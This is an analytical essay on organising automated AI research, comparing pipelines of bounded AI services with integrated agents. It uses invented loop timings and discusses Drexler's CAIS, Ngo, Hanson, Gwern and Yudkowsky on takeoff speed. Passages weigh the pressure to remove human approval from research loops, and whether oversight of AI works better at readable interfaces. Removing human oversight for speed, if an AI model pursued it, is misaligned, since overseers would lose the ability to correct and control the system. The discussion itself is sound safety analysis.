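# Splitting AI research among bounded services or giving it to integrated agents: coordination costs and the pace of takeoff

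## Two ways to organise automated AI research, and what a handoff costs

Artificial intelligence research is mostly experimental work. Someone has an idea for improving a model, changes some code, trains or tests the changed model, and uses the results to decide what to try next. Developers now give much of this work to AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a code editor or a search engine over many steps. Developers can assign each step of a project to a different AI system, which passes its result on, or they can let one agent carry the project from the first idea to the final result. Which arrangement gets research done faster, and by how much?

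Takeoff is the period in which AI speeds up its own improvement, because better systems do AI research faster, which in turn produces better systems. Its pace depends partly on how long each round of research takes, and how developers divide the work affects that time.

### One research loop

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes the research cycle as "change code, launch experiments, read results, and choose the next move". One pass through this cycle is a *research loop*. Suppose an agent is trying to make a small language model learn more from the same amount of computation. It proposes a change, perhaps a different schedule for the learning rate (the size of the adjustments made during training). It edits the training script and launches a run. When the run ends, it compares the model's score on text held back from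 training with that of the best earlier version. Then it keeps or discards the change, records what happened and picks the next idea.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists nearly the same steps for systems modelled on AutoResearch, a program that has an agent repeatedly improve a training script. It adds that each run should stop after a fixed number of minutes, so that one failed experiment cannot use up the budget, and that the agent should revert any change that worsens the score.

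The steps come in a strict order, since nobody can analyse a run that has not finished. The last step, choosing the next idea, also draws on nearly everything before it. To choose well, an agent needs the score, the reason for the change, and probably details such as an odd jump in the training curve at hour six.

### Pipelines and integrated agents

A *service* is an AI system that does one bounded task with bounded resources and returns a result. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler modelled advanced AI as a collection of such services, which he called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). In a *decomposed pipeline*, a different service does each step of the research loop. An *integrated agent* carries a project through all the steps, keeping track of the project as a whole. A *handoff* is the passing of work from one worker or service to another, and an *interface*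 is the agreed form in which one step passes its result to the next.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. In their single-agent systems, one model does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one sequential loop. A system still counts as single-agent if the model uses tools or criticises its own drafts.

The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) is integrated in this sense. It works on one hypothesis at a time, writes out the motivation for it, edits the code, submits one experiment to the computing cluster and stops until the job ends. A research log records every hypothesis, the exact change, the budget and the result. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a loop with divided roles. In each round, a Researcher writes a complete training script and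 a Code Fixer rewrites it to repair hidden faults before it runs. A Criticizer gives a single strategic instruction only when progress stalls.

Each system has some features of the other. The Researcher handles both the idea and the code, two steps that a full pipeline would separate. The integrated agent must read its log at the start of every session, so the log is a handoff between sessions. An integrated agent therefore has fewer handoffs than a pipeline, but usually still has some.

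Splitting the steps is a separate choice from training the parts together or running several copies at once, though writers on the subject often treat the three as one choice.

A pipeline can run on a single model, because the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, can prompt it differently at each stage to provide different services. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system with distinct phases for generating ideas, experimenting and plotting. In the experimental phase, Claude Sonnet 4 writes both the plan and the code. The system runs the experiments in each new batch in parallel, with a one-hour limit on each, and a model then picks the most promising result as the starting point for the next stage.

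In *end-to-end training*, developers train a whole system on its final result and let it learn its own internal division of labour. In *Comments on CAIS*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) distinguishes this from splitting a system into parts. He accepts that a system may have separate modules, but doubts that humans can specify the modules' roles and interfaces as well as training can. Two services could, in principle, be trained together to write notes that the other can use. But in *Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan (2026) of the coding-agent company Cognition reports that helper agents do not by default send their manager messages for the rest of the team, because nobody has trained the models in settings that required it.

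*Parallel copies* are several integrated agents working on different attempts at once. A laboratory with a hundred of them has a hundred projects in progress, none of them divided among agents. Evidence that many agents outperform one therefore need not favour pipelines. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) gives the example of a theorem by Tang and colleagues that people often cite in favour of decomposition. In that theorem, the gain comes from several agents answering the same step independently, and no agent hands anything to another.

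### Where the overhead comes from

*Coordination overhead* is the time, computation and error that exist only because developers have split the work. An eight-hour wait for a training run is not overhead, since an integrated agent would wait just as long. Kim and colleagues attribute the overhead to a difference in memory, in that a single agent has access to its full history, while a group has to compress that history into messages.

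Part of the overhead of a handoff is writing and reading the interface. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example from literature search. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent, or *orchestrator*, assigns subtasks to subagents and combines their results. When the lead agent's brief was as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 and two others duplicated each other's searches on current supply chains. Anthropic's remedy was a longer brief with an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries, which improves accuracy but takes more work to write and read.

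In the same system, the lead agent launched its subagents in a group and had to wait for all of them to return, so one slow search could hold up the whole project. The lead agent also could not redirect a subagent that had started badly.

Lost context is harder to see. Suppose a coding service halves the learning rate to rescue an unstable training run, then reports only that the run finished with a better score. The analysis service then credits the new idea with a gain that may have come from the lower learning rate. An integrated agent would have the change in its own history. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that critical details are often lost after several handoffs through an orchestrator.

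Agents may also invent information they lack. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave two copies of a model half a puzzle each and compared their joint score with that of one copy that had the whole puzzle. In the failed conversations, agents asserted facts that neither half contained, did not ask their partner for what they lacked, committed to an answer before combining the halves, or accepted the partner's answer without recomputing it. The researchers chose puzzles that a single model should solve easily, so the losses come from coordination, not difficulty. We can only guess how far these losses carry over to research.

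Then someone has to fit the parts together. Suppose one service writes the script that loads the training data, another writes the evaluation script, and each chooses separately which examples to hold back for testing. Both scripts run without error, but the score is meaningless because the model has trained on some of its test questions. Engineers call a design *modular* if they can change its parts separately through fixed interfaces, and *interdependent* if changing one part forces changes in others. These two scripts look modular but are interdependent. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, describes the general problem by saying that "actions carry implicit decisions". The problem is common. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review, describes a study in which Cemri and colleagues examined seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and sorted the failures into fourteen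 kinds, including conflicting assumptions and incomplete passing of context.

An undetected fault often means repeating the training run, the step that uses the most compute. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* gives its Code Fixer and Criticizer a stronger model than its Researcher because a wrong call in those roles wastes hours of computation on several processors. Integrated agents also waste runs on their own bugs, so only the waste that a handoff causes counts as coordination overhead.

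### A fifteen-hour loop

Some invented figures help to show how these costs combine. They are not estimates of any real system.

| Step | Hours | What the handoff after it must carry |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1 | The change to make, and why it should help |
| Code | 3 | The script, its settings and any shortcuts in it |
| Run | 8 | The scores, and anything odd in the training record |
| Analysis | 2 | The likely cause of the result, and how firm it is |
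| Next decision | 1 | The new direction, and what has already failed |

An integrated agent needs 15 hours for the loop. Five services need five handoffs, because the decision at the end feeds the next idea. If each handoff takes half an hour of writing, reading and waiting, the loop lasts 17.5 hours, or 17% longer. (That percentage holds for these durations only, and it shifts if AI shortens some steps more than others.)

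Handoffs also introduce errors. If the receiving service understands each handoff correctly 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, all five handoffs succeed in 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of loops. The time lost in the other 23% depends on when the misunderstanding is noticed. If the next service spots it at once, fixing it takes another half hour. If it is found only at the end and the whole loop has to start again, each successful loop takes an average of 17.5 ÷ 0.77, or nearly 23 hours, about 50% longer than the original 15. In that case, misunderstandings add about twice as much time as the handoff delays. This comparison favours the integrated agent because it assumes that the agent never loses track of its own work.

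Anchan and Sen measured a figure close to 95%, though on a bookkeeping task. They had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, keep a running balance through a list of transactions, some of which referred back to earlier ones. After twelve transactions, the model did the next five twice, once by continuing the same conversation and once by starting afresh from a handoff note. After adjusting for the extra text the continuing agent had to carry, they found that the agent working from a note was between 93% (with the shortest notes) and 98.5% (with the longest) as likely as the continuing agent to get the next stretch right. Five handoffs at those rates would leave between 68% and 93% of loops intact. The uncertainty is large, and for notes of middle length the interval runs from a gain of about 10% to a loss of about 16%. A research handoff has to carry much more than a balance and a list of open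 items, so the true loss in research could well be greater.

### What splitting buys

The eight-hour run takes eight hours under either arrangement. To finish as quickly as the integrated agent, the services in the invented example would have to do the other seven hours of work in four and a half hours.

One is specialisation. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* uses a cheaper model for the constant work of writing scripts and a stronger one for rarer judgements. Yan found that when Cognition paired leading models from different developers, the gain came from sending each subtask to the model that did it best, since some are better at debugging and others at writing tests. He gives no figures.

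Parallel work can save far more time if the work can be divided. Anthropic had its lead agent start three to five subagents together, each using several tools at once, which cut the time for complex literature queries by up to 90%. Its multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as an ordinary chat, while agents in general used about four times as many. The steps of a single research loop depend on one another, so splitting them among subagents that run in sequence uses more tokens without saving time. A pipeline can overlap its loops by having the idea service draft the next proposal while the current experiment runs on the cluster, but the service then drafts without knowing the result. Parallel copies of an integrated agent offer much the same gain with no handoffs between steps.

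Independent checks may be the best argument for a second worker. Yan reports that Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each batch of code its coding agent submits, and that about 58% of them are severe. These are a company's figures about its own product. The review works best when the reviewer shares none of the coder's context. Yan argues that this is because models make worse decisions as their context grows, and because a reviewer who starts from the code alone can question instructions the coder took for granted. The reviewer also needs explicit criteria. Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to judge whether the work is "good" will approve whatever it receives.

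The bookkeeping experiment supports the point about long contexts. Before any adjustment, the model failed on 5.2% of steps when it continued from its full history and on 2.0% when it started from a note of middle length. On that task, the benefit of a fresh start outweighed the loss of information, so splitting worked better. A single agent can get the same benefit by clearing its own context and continuing from a summary. Anchan and Sen count that as decomposition without a second agent, and it loses information at every reset, as a handoff does.

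## The case for bounded services

Drexler has made the fullest case that AI research can run at full speed when many services share the work. When he published his report in 2019, many people who worried about advanced AI pictured a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent that would rewrite itself, and get better at doing so, until it far outstripped its makers. Drexler agreed that AI might come to improve very fast, but he saw no need for such an agent. In his model, services take over the tasks of AI research one by one, and what improves is the shared stock of methods, components and tools.

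He was therefore arguing against a system that changes itself without limit, whereas today's research agents each work towards an assigned goal on a limited budget. Some of his arguments still apply to the choice between a pipeline and an integrated agent, but others show only that nobody needs a system that rewrites itself.

### Automating one task at a time

People do every task in AI research now, so if AI can eventually do every task that people do, it can do all of those too. Drexler infers that developers can hand over each task as soon as some system does it well enough, without waiting for a system that does them all. By 2017, researchers had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to find better network designs and better rules for adjusting a network during training. In a 2018 talk, Drexler added that automated methods had become better than people at choosing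 hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training starts. People still had to define the range of designs to search, and he expected that to remain true for some time. Even so, narrow automation would let people build and test their ideas faster.

This argument's main strength is that the gains arrive early. In the invented fifteen-hour loop, a service that cut the coding from three hours to half an hour would save a sixth of the time. If briefing the service and taking back its script each took half an hour, the laboratory would still save a tenth. But the argument is about the order in which systems arrive. Once an agent can do all the steps, the laboratory has to compare it with the services on speed, regardless of which came first.

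### The same work inside a box

A self-improving agent would still have to come up with new AI methods, build systems that use them, test those systems and choose among the results. Drexler argues that putting these functions inside one agent removes none of them and gives only "the illusion of simplicity". It also adds the requirement that they all fit together in one autonomous system. He concludes that such an agent is harder to build than the collection of services and can do nothing that the collection cannot.

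He is right that both arrangements need the same functions, but they may take different amounts of time. One person can read a French novel and write the English version, or one person can take notes on the French and another turn the notes into English. The work is the same, but the pair will probably take longer and lose some of the jokes. Likewise, we can't tell from a list of the functions in a research loop how much each step has to pass to the next.

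The claim that a single agent is harder to build than a set of bounded services has become less convincing. Drexler had expected each service to come from its own specialised system. After GPT-4 appeared, he revisited his report and noted that one general language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He judged that this weakened his argument from complexity significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

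### Who does the coordinating

When many services share a project, something has to coordinate them. Drexler treats coordination as one more service, and AI can get better at it as it can at other tasks. His fully developed system would include services that coordinate the others and give the user a single seamless interface, so from outside it would look much like a capable agent.

That answers the objection that nobody would be in charge, but it does not show that coordination takes little time. If a coordinator sits between the five services of the invented loop, each result goes from a service to the coordinator and then to the next service, so five handoffs become ten. At half an hour each, they add five hours instead of two and a half, and the loop takes 20 hours. The coordinator would have to halve the time of each handoff to match the loop without it. It might do better if it writes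 clearer briefs than the services would write for each other, but we could only know by measuring.

Drexler claims that his model works "without sacrificing efficiency or generality", but he gives no figure for coordination costs. He knew of the criticism that differentiated systems could be expensive to develop. He replied that critics imagine an all-purpose system and ask how to divide it, whereas developers start with components and join them. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers has components for vision, planning and speech recognition that nobody had to separate from a larger system. This is a fair description of how companies build products from existing parts. A research project has fewer ready-made parts. Training libraries and standard tests carry over between projects, but the idea, the script and the analysis are new each time and have to fit together.

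Drexler comes closest to a measurement when he discusses how to match tasks to services. He proposes to represent both as long lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a task lies close to the services that suit it. Finding a service then means searching for close neighbours. Drexler cites an algorithm, which the retailer Alibaba uses to recommend products, that can pick a hundred close neighbours out of more than ten million entries in milliseconds on one processor. A project could therefore find the right service almost at once, even among millions. But unlike a recommended product, a service also has to be briefed. In Anthropic's system for literature search, the lead agent easily found subagents, but they duplicated work because their briefs were too short.

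When no existing service fits a task, Drexler would have another service build one. He pictures services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. A task that falls between the tiles goes to a broader system that can learn new tasks, and if that fails, to a still broader one that does AI research itself. He accepts that these back-up systems are slow and resource-intensive on first use, because they need data and computation for training. This matters little for a task that comes up often. But a service that takes twenty hours to build and saves one hour per use must be used twenty times to recover the building time, and research involves many tasks that nobody will repeat that often.

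Language models have made gaps in a set of services much easier to fill, because a developer can now turn a general model into a new service by writing a prompt, which may take minutes. But this works only because one model can do nearly everything, and a model like that could also take on the whole project.

### Dividing labour

Large companies can do things no individual can because they divide labour. In Drexler's example, organic chemists, financial managers, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers can train at the same time because each field depends little on the others. They can also work at the same time, and their managers need only a small part of what each specialist knows. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, since loosely connected bodies of knowledge suit separate, parallel learning.

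People have to specialise partly because they learn slowly and cannot copy what they know into one another. AI systems can copy skills, as Drexler points out, because a developer can download a trained skill. A language model also learns chemistry and finance in the same training run. The argument that specialisation saves learning is therefore much weaker for AI than for people. The argument that dividing work lets it be done in parallel holds up better, because two agents can do two unrelated tasks at once however much each knows.

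The steps of a research loop are related, however. They look more like the work of Adam Smith's pin-makers, whom Drexler also mentions and who divided one product into successive steps. But a pin-maker can see all he needs to know by looking at the wire the last worker hands him, while a service can learn far less from the score of a training run.

Drexler's evidence for specialisation includes a neural network design that Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017. A managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks, called experts, out of a pool of thousands. The experts all had the same architecture and nobody assigned them specialities, but during training they came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning. According to Drexler, such designs can raise a model's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little extra computation.

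So division of labour can help even with a task that looks indivisible. But the researchers trained the experts and the manager together, and the network learned what to pass between them. Drexler calls the experts' specialities peculiar, and an engineer would probably not have thought to define them. The result is better evidence that training can discover a useful division of labour than that people can design one, which is close to Ngo's argument against CAIS.

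### How large a bounded task can be

In his talk, Drexler argued that end-to-end training does not make this design work unnecessary, because a system still needs some task to train on. He asked what reward could teach one system organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and why anyone would call that one task. In the report, he recommends training each competence in depth and then combining them. He gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to predict what people will do. Children often chase balls in playgrounds but rarely on roads, so a system that learned only from driving would see too few cases. A model of human behaviour trained in many settings would serve the car better.

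Language models have since answered part of his question. Predicting the next word of a text is a single objective that teaches a model both chemistry and Greek, though not tennis. AI research also has a natural objective, which is how much a model improves for a given amount of computation. Developers could in principle train one system on that.

Drexler's model allows a single agent to carry out a bounded research project. In the talk, Drexler counted many agents as services, including self-driving cars. An agent with one research question, a week to work on it and a fixed allowance of computation would count too. Writing about systems for engineering design, Drexler says that how far developers integrate the components will be "a matter of convenience". The considerations he names are how easily they can isolate faults and how well they can see what the system is doing, but not speed.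 Anyone who wants to use his model to defend splitting a project among separate services therefore also has to assume that the split loses no time.

### Loosely coupled, but at what scale?

Drexler comes closest to supplying that premise when he describes the tasks of AI research as "loosely coupled", meaning that people can work on one without constantly consulting those who work on another. He holds that such tasks are enough to advance every part of the technology. His examples are training algorithms, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), architecture search and chip design. Each has its own specialists, and the fields mostly exchange finished products. A chip designer needs to know what calculations new models perform, but not which learning rates failed in training them. Network and chip designers sometimes have to work together, because a network that runs fast on one chip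 may run slowly on another. But "loosely coupled" is still about right as a description of the research community, which is what he points to.

Inside a research loop, more information has to pass between steps, and far more often. To use invented figures again, if one group spends six months on a new training method and another needs a week to learn and adopt it, the handoff adds about 4% to the time. In the fifteen-hour loop, the handoffs add 17%.

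Automation could create the same problem for the whole community. Drexler expects feedback loops to tighten as AI takes over more tasks. If one group could invent a method in a week but another still needed a week to adopt it, the handoff would double the total time. The fields would stay loosely coupled only if adopting a method sped up about as much as inventing one.

When Drexler describes research-like work in detail, he keeps the repeated steps together. In his system for engineering design, one part talks with the client and another turns the client's wishes into formal specifications. A single core then repeatedly proposes, simulates and scores designs. His finer divisions are by subject, with different methods for integrated circuits, aircraft structures and organic chemistry. The core could still consist of several services, but he gives no reason to think that splitting it would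 save time.

One of Drexler's examples, architecture search, splits a research loop and works well. A neural network or an evolutionary algorithm (which varies earlier designs and keeps the best) proposes a new network, then conventional software builds and tests it and returns the result. The proposal is in a fixed format and the reply can be a single score, so almost no information can be lost in the handoff. Drexler said in 2018 that automated systems had begun to outperform human designers at this task.

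The split works because people decided in advance what would count as a proposal and what would count as a result. In open-ended research, the agent has to work that out as it goes, and may then need far more than a score to choose the next experiment. Research loops can be loosely coupled when someone has already fixed the search space, but probably not when choosing it is part of the job.

### Keeping people out of the loop

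A pipeline could also lose time if people had to check the work between steps. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a reply to Drexler written soon after his report appeared, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Peter McCluskey on a project to cure cancer in which people would break the goal into narrower ones and verify that each was safe. McCluskey thought the checking might delay a cure by hours or by months, compared with a single agent.

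Drexler distinguishes three ways people can take part in research. They can participate, which means acting inside the research loop and possibly delaying it. They can also guide the research by setting goals and assessing results, or monitor it so they can step in if something looks dangerous. Guidance and monitoring can both happen outside the loop. He applies this distinction to basic research on algorithms and training methods, which need not affect the outside world directly. He expects people to stay closely involved in fields that do, such as medicine.

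The difference in time can be large. If a person has to approve each new experiment and takes eight hours overnight, the fifteen-hour loop becomes a 23-hour loop. If the same person reviews the results after every twenty loops, the eight hours add less than 3%. The same is true of an integrated agent, which people can also guide and monitor from outside, so Drexler's argument answers an objection to services but doesn't show that they are faster. Services may still be safer, since Hanson observes that Drexler and his critics all seem to find the interfaces between services easier to see and control than the insides.

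### Lumpy tasks

Hanson had already argued that no single AI project would suddenly leap ahead of the world, because innovation rarely comes in large lumps. He reads Drexler as making a similar argument about tasks. A task is lumpy if splitting it among several services would make it much less efficient. Rohin Shah, one of the critics Hanson quotes, expected a single agent to outperform services at most tasks once someone could build one, so in Hanson's terms he thinks most tasks are lumpy.

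Hanson compares the expectation of one unified AI to an old mistake about firms. Marx and Engels thought capitalism would end with a few giant firms running everything, but most scholars now doubt that even unregulated firms would grow so large. Economists explain the size of firms partly by whether they make things themselves or buy them from other firms. A firm does better to make things itself when they must fit closely with its core decisions or would be hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, Hanson says, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. He suspects that people who foresee one unified AI overestimate how easily huge firms form and how easily anyone can build large software without internal structure.

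The make-or-buy rule applies differently to different parts of AI research. A laboratory could specify a benchmark fairly completely and have an outsider build it. Choosing the next experiment is harder to contract out, because the choice depends on the project's central decisions and nobody could list in advance everything it should take into account. By this rule, a laboratory would keep the whole research loop in-house and buy some of the surrounding work.

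The comparison with firms has limits, though. Firms are wary of contracts partly because suppliers have their own interests, which is less of a concern when one laboratory runs all the services. Even a firm that makes something itself divides the work among its employees. Hanson's examples are therefore better evidence about how many companies will supply AI than about how many agents should share a project.

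Hanson's point about structure is more direct. He notes that the best machine learning systems of the time already had a lot of structure, and he expects systems of much larger scope to need far more. That seems likely, but the structure can be inside a trained network, as it was with the translation experts, or in the log and tools of a single agent, rather than in separate services.

Looking back after GPT-4, Drexler kept most of his model. He noted that developers were adapting general models to particular roles through prompts and further training, which made them better, cheaper and more reliable in those roles. He moved from a flat pool of services that a system picks from as needed towards fairly stable delegation among systems with defined roles. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable. But the benefits he lists apply to single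 steps of a project. A specialised coding model may write a better script for less money, but the project may still finish later if the other services need an extra hour to work out what the script does.

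## The case for integrated agents

Ngo wrote his reply to Drexler after several conversations with him, and he accepted much of the model. He thought services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do them all. He suggested that a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as a lawyer does. But he expected a unified agent to do better than any collection of services at the hardest work, including fundamental research.

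### Keeping the whole in view

Ngo argues that many complex tasks do not split neatly into subtasks, and gives writing his post *Comments on CAIS* as an example. As he wrote, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. This impression came from conversations and essays, drew on much else he knew, and kept changing during the writing. He could not see how CAIS would divide the work of understanding a high-level idea among several services or, if one service did all the understanding, how it would work with another that wrote the essay.

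Suppose an integrated agent thinks a new learning-rate schedule will help because it steadies early training. While writing the code, it finds that the existing script already does this another way, so the idea needs a different test. The agent can change its plan immediately, whereas a coding service with a fixed brief will probably write the script in the brief.

Ngo's post is also evidence for the other side, because he put his impression of a 210-page report into words that other people could use. But he revised the summary after Drexler commented on early drafts, and he still warned that he had probably misrepresented Drexler in places. So people can convey a high-level idea in writing, but it takes time and some of the idea is lost, though Ngo does not estimate how much.

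### Interfaces that people can read

Ngo also objects to the weaker requirement that people be able to understand what each part does and how the parts communicate. He expected systems built under that rule to perform much worse than systems that learn their own arrangement, because we are not clever enough to work out the best ways to organise thought. He pointed out that learned representations were beating human-designed ones even on the fairly simple tasks of 2019.

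He also thinks CAIS cannot drop the rule. If any component that did useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the brain would be one, and the combination would have all the usual dangers of a single powerful agent. The safety case for services depends on each one doing a specific, known task.

Ngo thinks his objection probably also applies, though less strongly, to iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI by repeatedly splitting hard questions into easier ones. People must be able to do the tasks at the bottom, but the layers of splitting above them can be too complicated for people to follow.

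Language models have since produced an in-between case, in which agents write briefs and reports to one another in English. People can read these messages, but nobody specified their contents in advance, and the models learned the language mostly from human text rather than from working together. Readable messages may still leave out information. An analysis service might find a pattern in a training curve that would take a page to describe, and write only a sentence about it. But an integrated agent that resumes work from a written log has the same problem.

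### One model, several services

People use mostly the same mental faculties for most of the tasks they can do. Ngo argues that if services also turn out to need similar faculties, merging them into one system would be more efficient. It would be better still if that system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, because nobody would have to retrain it. He says it would then no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

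The spread of general language models supports this argument better than it supports Ngo's others. But it is evidence about how many models a developer should train, and a pipeline that runs on a single model still loses information at every handoff.

### Removing people and adding an overseer

Ngo expects strong pressure to remove people from systems of services. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. The separate systems would then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them.

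Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a similar argument about tool AIs, which only give people information, and agent AIs, which act on their own. It relies on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take most of the time. If a person accounts for half the delay in each of a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of decisions. Gwern's other example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, according to Gwern, the human partner's mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

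Shah replied to Ngo that keeping a person in the loop need not slow things down much, because the AI adviser would do most of the thinking and the person would only have to check that the reasoning made sense. Ngo answered that the AI would then be the chief executive and the person more like a board of directors.

These arguments count against having a person approve every step, but a pipeline can run without people too. Amdahl's law does apply to handoffs, however. If better models cut the seven hours of work around the training run in the invented loop to one hour, and the handoffs took as long as before, the handoffs would add 28% to the time instead of 17%. (Better models might shorten the handoffs as well.)

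Without people to combine the services, an overseer would have to do it. Ngo thinks this is hard because getting modules to work well together on new tasks takes a broad understanding of the world. The overseer would also have to work over very long periods to carry out complex plans and monitor them. An overseer with those abilities would be close to the integrated agent that services were supposed to make unnecessary. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of bounded services as well. The original disagreement would then recur over how well a divided overseer could compete.

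Shah suggested one way to divide a long task between two time-limited services. A planning service thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and an executing service takes the plan in its current state and does the next step. Together they can carry out a task of any length. The weak point is the plan, which serves as the interface between them. If the tenth experiment undermines the reasoning behind the plan, the executing service has to notice and send the plan back. To do that reliably, it would need to understand the plan about as well as the planning service does.

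Ngo sums up his objections by arguing that it is harder to make sure more powerful services are safe on their own, but also harder to combine less powerful ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Suppose the laboratory in the invented loop gives the idea, the analysis and the next decision to one service, and the code and the run to another. This cuts the handoffs per loop from five to two, and the time from 17.5 hours to 16. If each handoff succeeds 95% of the time, about 90% of loops finish without a misunderstanding, up from 77%. But the first service now both chooses the direction of the research and judges whether its own ideas worked. A laboratory that cared only about speed would keep merging services until the lost benefits of specialists and independent checks outweighed the time saved.

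### Why one mind might outpace an organisation

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that groups of people use their combined brainpower very inefficiently. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played an online game against a World Team in which more than fifty thousand people took part at least once. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, another master advised it, and about five thousand people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. By Yudkowsky's rough count, the voters had ten thousand times as many synapses (connections between brain cells) as Kasparov.

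He explains this partly by bandwidth. When two processors can't copy their internal states to each other, the receiving one has to spend computation on rebuilding information the sender already had. Members of the World Team had to explain their analysis of a position in words, because they couldn't copy their state of mind into a hundred others who would each explore a variation.

Kasparov's game against the World Team is weak evidence about AI services. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which he says weakens the evidence substantially. The World Team also played far better than its strongest members could have alone, so coordination helped even through a slow channel. Most of the voters were much weaker players than Kasparov, whereas services that run on one model are all equally skilled. A better test would have been one Kasparov against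 a committee of Kasparovs who had to divide up the analysis of each move.

Yudkowsky also believes that science benefits much more from extra time than from extra scientists. He judges that progress was no faster from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970, even though there were vastly more scientists. One explanation is that discoveries must come in sequence because each builds on earlier ones. In that case, he says, AI running on more hardware would not scale much better than human scientists do. He thinks the more likely cause is the way people organise science, which need not limit a single AI that expands onto more hardware.

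That explanation supports the case for AI in general more than the case for a single agent. Yudkowsky lists ways human science wastes effort, including years of schooling, sleep, working hours spent on other things and poor decisions by institutions. Both AI services and an integrated agent would avoid the first three, and either might suffer from bad management. He also lists people's need to communicate through speech and other slow channels, which is the item that clearly separates one mind from many services.

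Fast thinkers may also have to wait for slow experiments. Yudkowsky notes that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their researchers' thinking limits the pace. But astronomers schedule every minute on their telescopes, so thinking faster would not get them more observing time. The invented loop is somewhere in between. Even if thinking took no time, the eight-hour run would remain, so neither a pipeline nor an integrated agent could finish the original fifteen-hour loop more than about twice as fast. To speed up research much more than that, an agent would have to choose better experiments and so need fewer of them.

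Gwern's second argument is that an agent can learn more efficiently than a passive system because it decides what to learn from. Suppose a researcher wants to find the highest learning rate at which training stays stable, out of a hundred possible settings. Trying settings at random might take most of the hundred runs, but choosing each run to halve the remaining range takes about seven. Gwern cites a similar theoretical result in which, on a toy problem, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error rate of ε from an amount proportional to 1/ε to one proportional to log(1/ε).

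The gain is large, but a pipeline of services could achieve it too. As in architecture search, each run produces a single fact, in this case whether training stayed stable, and services can pass that on without losing information.

Gwern also gives a proof, which he calls trivial, that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to take no action beyond answering questions, so it can do whatever a tool does and sometimes more. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. One could similarly argue that an integrated agent is never slower than a pipeline, because it can imitate one by writing itself a note and clearing its memory between steps. But it would need to know when to do that. In Anchan and Sen's bookkeeping experiment, the model made more mistakes with its full history than with a medium-length note, so it evidently had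 not learned to ignore the excess.

### Services first, integrated systems later

Shah agreed with Drexler that collections of services would come first, since structured systems are usually available sooner and need less computation. But he expected well-integrated systems to replace them gradually as computation, data and model size grew. His main evidence was that image recognition and language processing had improved greatly when researchers replaced a series of separate components with one network trained end to end. Robotics seemed to be going the same way. He also cited intuitions, such as that people understand one another far better than explicit psychological theories can explain. He accepted that structured systems would cope better with situations unlike those in their training.

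Two years later, Shah put the claim more precisely. For each task, there is a threshold of data, model size and computation above which an end-to-end system does better than a structured one on the kinds of cases it trained on. Below the threshold, the structured system usually does better. Harder tasks have higher thresholds, so at any given time structured systems do the most complex tasks that AI can manage. As resources grow, integrated systems take over those tasks, and people find harder ones that only structured systems can do. Shah expected this to continue until AI reached human level and a little beyond, and made no prediction after that.

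If he is right, integrated agents should take over short research loops with a clear score fairly early and months-long research programmes much later. In the meantime, a laboratory might give each experiment to one integrated agent and divide the programme among many of them.

Shah's thesis is hard to refute with a single comparison. If a pipeline beats an integrated agent on a difficult project this year, he can say the project is still above the threshold. Testing it would mean giving the same task to both arrangements over several generations of models and seeing whether the integrated agent catches up and stays ahead.

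### From single tasks to a research programme

The successes on Shah's list had a signal that was fast and took few resources to produce, which research mostly lacks. Training software can compare each guess by a photo-labelling network with the right answer immediately, millions of times. At fifteen hours a loop, a thousand agents working without a break would need 625 days to complete a million loops. If the only signal were the outcome of a programme of a hundred loops, the thousand agents would produce about 16 results a day, each after two months of work. Training would then have to identify which of the hundreds of decisions in each programme had helped.

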